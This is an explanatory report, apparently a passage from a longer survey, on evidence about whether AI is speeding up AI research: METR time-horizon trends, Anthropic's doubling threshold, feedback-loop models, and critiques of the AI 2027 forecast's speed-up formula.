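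METR had rejected a sigmoid curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It also pointed out that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Estimates for later models exceed the ceiling implied by the fitted sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025. On METR's old tasks, o3 and Grok 4, the leading models released just before and after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. Since the fitted curve passes close to the data, its ceiling should be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval started at 110. The lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, is also well above 200 minutes. Some of that difference could come from the new tasks,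 but switching to them raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which a system's underlying ability and its reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid and multiply together:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In the model, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would give only about 6½ hours by then. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already nearly twice that in February, so growth exceeded both forecasts before they were due to diverge.

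Even forecasters who expected fast growth guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks.

The sigmoid fits have therefore done badly as forecasts, but the idea behind the second model is harder to reject. Ge and colleagues prove that several technologies, each following its own sigmoid, can produce a long period of rapid growth when their effects multiply. In their simplest version, three such technologies give an initial growth rate of 3, which falls to about 2 when the first levels off, then to 1, and finally to 0. A new technology that arrives in time can keep the growth rate up. A long exponential trend could therefore be a series of breakthroughs, and its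 past smoothness would not guarantee another. Ge and colleagues leave the likelihood of another breakthrough to people who know the field, and offer their model as a plausible alternative, not a definitive rebuttal.

### The newest figures

On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest test results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, which is the length of task that models can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

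A 40-hour horizon would be about twelve times the ceiling implied by the simple sigmoid and at the top of the range the forecaster gave in January. The doubling time is longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) METR reported at the start of the year, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its previous change of tasks shifted the post-2024 doubling time by 20 days, even though the models were the same.

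GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on ECI in September, 17 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year. By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores.

A version of the index that Anthropic maintains for its own models shows a larger change. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio compares two rates in points a year, so it does not mean Anthropic's models are 1.9 times as capable.

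Progress looks less impressive on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similar results at Epoch AI, where six models attempted tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

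Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and so exaggerate what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This comparison covers only a few months, but it measures growth over time, so it is more relevant to the pace of progress than low scores on judgement tests. A model can score far below the human standard on those tests and still be improving quickly.

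### What capability trends can't separate

None of these trends measures research progress alone. Developers can raise a model's ECI score or time horizon with better algorithms, but also with more training compute, more or better data, or more computation each time the model runs. As in the statistical studies, a steady rise in capability could therefore hide a change in the pace of research.

The acceleration of 2024 illustrates the difficulty. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis, estimated that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable part of compute spending. The reasoning is that a developer can multiply a small budget several times over in a year, but not once it is a large part of the total. If so, the trend would speed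 up and slow down again because of how developers allocated compute, even if researchers discovered better methods at a constant rate.

The slowdown had not happened by November, according to Faisal's account. Researchers outside the companies can't tell from the scores alone whether better methods or more compute kept growth so high. METR had access to more than scores during an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Afterward, it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration there, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to the use of AI.

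## What AI developers' own records show about the pace of research

METR's investigation at Anthropic produced the most direct evidence so far that AI has sped up research. Most other figures from AI developers measure how much work AI does or how productive employees feel, both of which can rise steeply while progress hardly speeds up.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

Developers' records cover four quantities that are easy to confuse: what share of the work AI does, how fast people finish a task, how much useful research they produce, and how fast AI systems improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects on progress.

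Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now writes most of the company's code. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains, human code review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of time the sped-up part originally took, and s is how many times as fast that part is now. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher works 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's overall speed.

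Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also measures a share of work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing the work under human supervision. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

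The index has risen more than 26-fold, but research has not sped up nearly that much. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, research would speed up by a factor of 1.35 under Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Naam points out in the September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none autonomously.

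Estimates of how much AI speeds up a task are usually self-reported. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists estimates from a low of 1.4- to 2-fold, in a survey of technical workers (METR, 2026), to a high of about fourfold, among Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview. METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work, which can differ a lot. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a tool in a tenth of the usual time gains little if the tool wasn't worth building.

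By October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

Research output is harder to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily more research. In a test of research decisions, which is a closer measure, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That improvement in judgement still doesn't show how many more discoveries the company makes.

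### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress, which a model crosses if AI causes a sustained doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve. The company reports its assessments in the system cards it publishes with new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

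Later estimates are closer to the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a speed-up of at least 1.5, based on the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and one of about 1.7, based on the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's November figure is 1.9. All three are below 2, although METR's confidence interval extends above it.

METR's figure and the Haiku card's are both ratios of slopes on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio is 1.9. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and continued at the same rate as before. That argument is hard to defend when the unreleased models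 are included.

The ratio depends on whether a point represents the same amount of improvement throughout the scale. If each point gained since October 2025 represented three-quarters as much improvement as an earlier one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. If each represented a third more, it would rise to 2.5. METR warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

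Converting points into another unit also changes how large the acceleration looks. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that a gain of five points roughly doubles a model's time horizon. By that rule, horizons in the example above would have grown fourfold a year at the old pace and about 14-fold at the new one. The number of doublings per year is still 1.9 times as high, but the yearly growth factor is about 3.5 times as large.

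Allowing for uncertainty beyond the statistical error in the index, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the total. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old level, just short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. The baseline period included some AI help, so a comparison with a company that had none would give a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

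For overall progress to double, progress from research would have to more than double. Suppose compute growth supplied half of the old pace and, as METR found, did not speed up. Progress from better algorithms and data, which supplied the other half, would then have to triple. The even split is Jurkovic's assumption for 2024, and METR did not measure it at Anthropic.

### How fast-growing uplift can stay hidden

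Few forecasters expected an acceleration this large in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Such changes are hard to anticipate partly because AI's contribution can grow quickly for a long time before it affects the overall pace of research.

Uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies the speed of research, so AI's contribution is uplift minus one. If uplift rises from 1.05 to 1.10, AI's contribution doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, but the pace of research rises by less than 5%. The table continues this doubling and assumes the pace without AI stays constant.

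| Uplift | AI's contribution (uplift minus one) | Rise in pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | – |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 4.8% |
| 1.20 | 0.20 | 9.1% |
| 1.40 | 0.40 | 16.7% |
| 1.80 | 0.80 | 28.6% |
| 2.60 | 1.60 | 44.4% |

AI's contribution doubles in every row. The first two increases would disappear in the noise of any capability trend, while the last two would be hard to miss. In general, if the contribution grows at a continuous rate k and uplift is u, then

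growth rate of the pace = k × (u − 1) / u

When AI's contribution doubles every year, k is 0.69. The pace then grows by about 3% a year at an uplift of 1.05 and by 35% a year at an uplift of 2. On this argument, a straight trend line up to 2025 is weak evidence about what comes next, because AI's contribution was too small to bend it.

The opposing view is that the trend already includes AI's help, so a forecaster who adds a separate speed-up for AI counts it twice. Some engineers were reporting threefold speed-ups in coding while capability trends still looked steady. If those reports were accurate, progress without AI would have been slower than the trend. For example, if AI's speed-up of research rose from 1x to 1.5x while the overall pace stayed flat, research without AI must have slowed by a third, and multiplying the flat trend by 1.5 would count the speed-up again.

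The Jones equation strengthens this objection because it implies that research effort must keep growing just to hold the pace steady. An uplift that triples over two years adds about 0.55 a year to the growth rate of effort. That is comparable to the growth in staff and would be an important part of any steady trend. An uplift that rises from 1.05 to 1.10 adds less than 0.05 a year, which makes almost no difference.

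The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI sped up research in the years used to fit the trend. Tripling coding speed doesn't triple the speed of research, since people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If faster coding made algorithmic progress 1.3 times as fast, and compute supplied half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by only 15%, which could easily go unnoticed. The opposing view becomes more convincing after 2025, because a trend fitted to Anthropic's latest models includes a large contribution from AI.

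*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model. It compares how strongly improvements in AI speed up research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. This feedback from AI to research can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

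### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this feedback. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified form, their condition is

r × e × c > 1

where r is the returns parameter, e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm).

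They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's data on compute and capability give a c of about 6.5. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, that release would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

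There is almost no direct evidence on e. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in the Mythos Preview card with February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released that month. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

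A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% a point, one extra point of capability produces enough extra research to add another 0.56 of a point, which adds another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. A loop with half the threshold strength would eventually double the pace of progress. Anthropic's pace could therefore have doubled without its loop being self-sustaining, so the doubling test can't show whether the loop is self-sustaining.

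The conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list Epoch AI's rougher guess of tenfold. With the same growth in research inputs, tenfold progress would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% a point, below their estimate of 9%. An r of 0.83, the Stockfish figure, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

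An average over 16 points may also be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to rise as models improve, and in the Anthropic polls self-reported productivity doubled within a few months of Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really had doubled, the loop would have passed the 15% threshold unless the newer model was more than about 4.5 points better. METR's doubts about the polls apply here too, so this calculation shows only that the answer could change quickly, not that it has.

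The paper also gives reasons why an acceleration might not last. AI may improve only some of the methods a system depends on. If two processes each use half of the compute, eliminating one's compute use entirely only doubles overall efficiency. AI may also improve faster at tasks with checkable answers, including much of AI research, than at other work.

In a METR (2026) note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

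### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he doubts that this help is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger.

That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15% in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Most of the difference could come from how much one trusts self-reported productivity. In their model, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a research uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6, rather than 4, over the 16 points.

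Naam's main evidence is a chart of OpenAI's internal research tasks, sorted by how long they would take a person. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of the time, which is 16 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario implied about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times as long.

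These gaps are in the level of ability, not its rate of growth. A factor of 16 is four doublings, or about 14 months of progress at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If horizons on real research tasks grew that fast, they would reach each milestone about 14 months later.

OpenAI's data contain some evidence that growth was slower than a doubling every 3.6 months. Naam reports that July's results were similar to the average for the whole seven months, but at that rate the July horizon should have been about 1.8 times the one in mid-April. The slow growth from June to October that he reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also suggests a slower rate.

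However, the chart measures how often AI works without help, not how much it speeds up research. A model that needs one correction during a four-hour task fails by this measure but may still save most of a day. The results could also look flat because researchers gave better models harder tasks, even if those tasks would take a person the same amount of time. Naam acknowledges that research tasks and benchmark tasks aren't directly comparable.

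Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a separate economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further gain requires more research spending. Their finding is compatible with METR's result, since a company can make faster progress while getting less progress for each dollar.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because, as The Decoder reports, it sees no flattening so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth suggests researchers find the help valuable, but it doesn't measure research progress.

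According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November report contradicts this for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has sped up by the same amount. Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data.

### Which figures outsiders have checked

METR is the only outside group known to have examined the pace of progress inside Anthropic in this depth. It had access to staff, training data, compute records and scores for unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

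| Figure | Who produced it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's scores | METR saw the internal data, but the public can't |
| About 80% of acceleration due to AI | METR | A guess by METR with wide uncertainty |
| Claude leads 26% of research work | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | None known |
| Staff 12 times as productive | Anthropic employees | METR reviewed it and gave it little weight |
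| 15-minute horizon on research tasks | OpenAI's data, as read by Naam | None known |
| 9% more research per index point | Cunningham and colleagues | Relies on Anthropic's staff survey |

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish a separate analysis.

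In an outside review in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

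Public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Cunningham and colleagues list what developers could publish without revealing their methods, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no usable public data on spending on AI models that do research.

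## The speed-up term in the AI 2027 model, and the dispute over it

In April 2025, AI developers had released few measurements of how much AI was speeding up research, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to rely on judgement in their timeline model for *AI 2027*. They estimated how much AI helped researchers at the time and how much a superhuman coder would help, then used a formula to estimate the speed-up in between. With their central estimates, the formula roughly halves the time until a superhuman coder arrives. Critics objected that the formula misdescribed the past, and that the model counted the same evidence for fast progress twice.

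### The distance to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best research engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

AI 2027 uses two methods to estimate the distance to a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The simpler one extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was then 15 minutes, using a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate is that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 16.3 doublings away, or 73 months if the doubling time stays constant.

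Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 10% to a trend that slows down, and 45% to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even without help from AI. On the superexponential trend, 16.3 doublings take 37 months, and an unlimited number would take only 45. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the median distance under this method was roughly 60 months.

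Lifland preferred the second method, which starts when AI systems reach a near-ceiling score on RE-Bench and adds up the time needed to close the remaining gaps. His central estimates are 18 months for handling longer tasks, 6.9 for lower cost and higher speed, 6 for working without outside feedback, 3 for larger codebases, 1.7 for skills specific to AI companies and 1.4 for handling several projects at once. He added 5.5 months for gaps he hadn't thought of, for a total of 42.5 months.

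### How much a superhuman coder would help

Lifland and Jurkovic used the AI R&D progress multiplier to convert these distances into dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at about 5 for a superhuman coder. In the timeline model, Jurkovic's median is 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's is 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40.

These figures are much lower than the speed-up in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a company with a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast, but the rest of the research process would speed up much less. By Amdahl's law, coding 100 times as fast makes research five times as fast only if coding originally took about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect a gain beyond the time saved on coding, because a company with abundant coding labour would set its priorities more flexibly.

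For the starting value, Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 10%, or a multiplier of 1.1.

### The formula for the years in between

The published code raises the multiplier by a constant percentage for each equal step towards the superhuman coder:

v = m₀ × (m_SC / m₀)^p

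total pace = (v + compute rate) / 2

Here v is the pace of algorithmic progress, m₀ is its starting value, m_SC is its value when the superhuman coder arrives, and p is the fraction of the distance already covered. The total is an average because Lifland and Jurkovic assume an even split between algorithms and compute in 2024.

For each day, the simulation calculates the current pace, adds that day's progress to the running total and recalculates p. Progress therefore raises the pace of further progress. The table shows a run with 60 months of progress to cover, m₀ = 1.1, m_SC = 8.5 and a constant compute rate of 1.

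| Distance covered | Algorithmic pace (v) | Total pace | Calendar months so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.42 | 12 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 2.03 | 21 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.05 | 27 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 4.75 | 31 |

The company makes 60 months of progress in about 31 months. The first quarter of that progress takes just over 12 months and the last quarter takes 4. With Jurkovic's multiplier of 5.5, the same 60 months of progress takes about 36 months.

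The length of the run depends on how v rises between the two multipliers, as well as on their values. If v rose by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, it would already be 4.8 at the halfway point, and the run would take only about 24 months. Neither Jurkovic's guess about current tools nor the estimate for a superhuman coder is a reason to prefer one pattern of growth over the other.

Because p is a fraction of the distance, the formula shortens long and short distances in the same proportion, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate and human research doesn't slow. It cuts Lifland's 73 months on a constant doubling time to 38, and his 37 months on a superexponential trend to 19. The superexponential trend and the speed-up formula each cut the time roughly in half, so together they cut it to about a quarter.

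In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) pointed out that even the "exponential" version of the forecast is superexponential in calendar time. A doubling that needs 4.5 months of progress takes 4.3 calendar months at the start of the run above and less than one at the end. The AI Futures Project accepted that the label could confuse readers and added a note that "exponential" describes the trend before any speed-up from AI.

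### When human research slows

Lifland and Jurkovic expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028 if no superhuman coder had arrived. They modelled this by halving the progress that people produce. The effect on v depends on how AI and human work combine.

If AI multiplies whatever people do, half as much human progress means half as much progress overall, so a v of 3 falls to 1.5. If AI adds to what people do, a v of 3 consists of 1 from people and 2 from AI. Halving the human part then leaves 2.5. The code takes the geometric mean of the two results:

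v after the slowdown = √[(v × 0.5) × (v − 0.5)]

For a v of 3, this gives √(1.5 × 2.5), or about 1.94.

The compromise gives an odd result when v is very large. The extra 0.5 that separates the two cases then hardly matters, but the geometric mean still cuts the pace by about 29%. Slower hiring would hold research back almost as much when AI did nearly all the work as when people and AI shared it. The code also halves the human contribution on a single date, whereas in the Jones equation, slower *growth* in research effort lowers the pace gradually over several years.

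Lifland and Jurkovic also halved the growth rate of compute from 2029. The 60-month run would start in April 2025 and finish in November 2027, before either slowdown begins. A 120-month run would take about 63 calendar months without the slowdowns and about 78 if they began at the start of 2028 and 2029. This helps explain why the simulated arrival dates cluster around 2027 but have a long tail. Lifland cited the expected slowdowns when he defended that cluster against critics.

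### Running the formula backwards

titotal also applied the formula to past years, using Jurkovic's central estimates and arguing that 2025 isn't a special year, so a sound rule should give sensible answers for earlier ones. The total pace came out at about 0.6 in 2022 and about 1.1 in 2025. titotal describes the later pace as 66% faster, but a rise from 0.6 to 1.1 is 83%.

The implied change in research is even larger. With the compute rate at 1, a total pace of 0.6 means v was 0.2, so algorithmic progress would have become more than five times as fast in about three years. Jurkovic, by contrast, believed AI had made it 3% to 30% faster.

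The discrepancy comes from using one number for two different comparisons. If v compares research with and without AI, it should fall below 1 only if AI tools slow researchers down. A value of 0.2 would mean the tools of 2022 had made research five times slower.

If v instead compares the pace of research with its pace in 2024, values below 1 make sense for earlier years, because fewer people and less compute were available. But 0.2 is still implausibly low for 2022. If algorithms improved threefold in 2024, a fifth of that pace would mean they improved by only about 25% in 2022. None of the statistical studies found an acceleration close to fivefold.

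titotal's diagnosis is that a starting value of 1.1 means nothing by itself, since only the ratio between v at different dates matters. To make the formula give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, one would have to lower the superhuman coder's multiplier to 1.17, which would remove nearly all of the future speed-up.

The two baselines also cause a smaller problem at the start of the forecast. Distance is measured in months at the 2024 rate, and researchers in 2024 already had the tools that Jurkovic credits with the 10% gain. Relative to 2024, v should therefore start close to 1 and end at about 7.7, so the 60-month run would take about 34 months instead of 31.

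### The rule Lifland meant to use

The AI Futures Project replied that the published formula was a bug. Lifland had meant to apply constant percentage growth only to AI's contribution, the multiplier minus one, and then add the one back:

v = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m_SC − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^p

He reasoned that going from a speed-up of X% to 2X% is about equally difficult for every X. In the worked example, AI's contribution rises 75-fold, from 0.1 to 7.5, which is a little over six doublings, or one for roughly every ten months of progress. Most of the effect on the pace comes from the last few doublings, as in the earlier example of uplift rising from 1.05 to 2.60.

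| Distance covered | v in the published code | v under the intended rule | v rising by equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 4.80 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 | 6.65 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Calendar months for the whole run | 31 | 39 | 24 |

All three rules start and end at the same multipliers, but the slowest run takes about 60% longer than the fastest. In the full simulation of the time-horizon method, the AI Futures Project found that correcting the bug moved the median arrival date back by nine months. The project paid titotal $500 for the critique.

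The corrected rule also gives more sensible values for the past. With the figures in the table, v is about 1.01 in early 2022 and can never fall below 1. The AI Futures Project compared a similar curve with six people's estimates of how much earlier AI systems had helped researchers, and found that the differences were within the range of uncertainty. Those estimates were guesses, including Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, so the comparison shows that the corrected rule matches what the forecasters believed but doesn't confirm that they were right.

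After the correction, the superexponential trend fitted METR's past data better, but the exponential trend fitted the three earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the superexponential trend's better fit largely to luck.

### Johnson's objection

Peter Johnson challenged the model in an online exchange with Lifland before titotal's critique appeared. He had found that changing the starting time horizon barely moved the earliest arrival dates. The superexponential trend reaches infinity after a fixed time, whatever horizon it starts from. With the forecasters' range of doubling times, that takes 25 to 90 months, and the research multipliers shorten it further.

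Lifland defended both parts of the model, and Johnson replied with an argument in three steps:

1. Epoch AI's evidence shows that research progress has slowed as a percentage of all progress, although it is constant in absolute terms.
2. The model assumes the opposite, and faster research would be enough by itself to explain why METR's time horizon had started to grow more quickly.
3. Using METR's faster trend to justify a separate superexponential term therefore counts the same evidence twice.

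Johnson at first wrote only that research progress had slowed. He then added the words about percentages and absolute terms, and said that the model used the percentage.

### One share, three different forecasts

With Johnson's correction, the first step concerns the algorithmic share of progress, which fell up to 2023 according to Ho and colleagues. Johnson said that progress was constant in absolute terms, so the step does not mean that research had slowed.

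He was right that algorithms' share of progress appears in the model, where it sets the weight of v in the total pace. If algorithms supplied 30% of progress in 2024 instead of 50%, the total pace would be 0.3v + 0.7, and the 60-month run with the published formula would take about 38 months instead of 31. Speeding up research would add less to overall progress, though research itself would be no slower.

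The effect of a lower share on the forecast depends on why the share is lower. In every case in the table below, algorithms would supply a third of progress without AI's help, and the rest of the run is the same as before.

| Why the share is one third | Total pace relative to 2024 | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| It was already one third in 2024 | (v + 2) / 3 | 36 |
| Compute growth has doubled since 2024 | (v + 2) / 2 | 24 |
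| Research without AI has slowed by half since 2024 | (v/2 + 1) / 2 | 48 |

The same share can therefore lengthen or shorten the forecast. Only the last row describes a slowdown in research. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, so the fall they found came before the model's baseline year and belongs in the first row. If the share was still that low in 2024, Johnson's evidence would justify adding about five months to this run.

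### Did the model count METR's trend twice?

Johnson next argues that the model's assumptions about research could already explain the faster growth in time horizons. When Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast, METR's data showed time horizons doubling every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 and every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the recent figure came from only a few models.

The forecasters estimate that AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%, which is far too little to account for that. If algorithms supply half of all progress, a speed-up of that size shortens a 7-month doubling time to between 6.9 and 6.1 months. Shortening it to 3.5 months would require algorithmic progress to become three times as fast.

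In titotal's backcast with the published code, the total pace rises by 83% between 2022 and 2025, which would explain most of the change in METR's trend. Johnson's second step therefore has some force against the published formula, but little against the intended rule, in which AI's effect before 2025 is small.

Lifland and Jurkovic justified the superexponential term partly by citing the recent speed-up in METR's data. They also argued from human experience that the jump from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the jump from one-day to two-day tasks. They used the same speed-up to choose a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, shorter than the long-run figure. The faster trend therefore affected the forecast in two places, apart from any contribution AI had made to research.

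It can be reasonable to use the same data twice, because a bend in a curve is evidence about both its current slope and whether that slope is changing. But a single jump to a faster rate would justify a shorter doubling time without implying that doublings will keep getting shorter. Epoch AI's later analysis, in which reasoning models follow their own steeper straight line, fits a single jump well. If progress did jump once, the 4.5-month starting point already includes much of the recent speed-up, and the superexponential term needs other evidence.

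Lifland replied to Johnson that the model contains two separate mechanisms. AI can speed up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Independently, each further increase in effective compute may lengthen the time horizon by a larger factor than the last. He asked for arguments against including either mechanism, but agreed that the write-up should have given the superexponential term more prominence.

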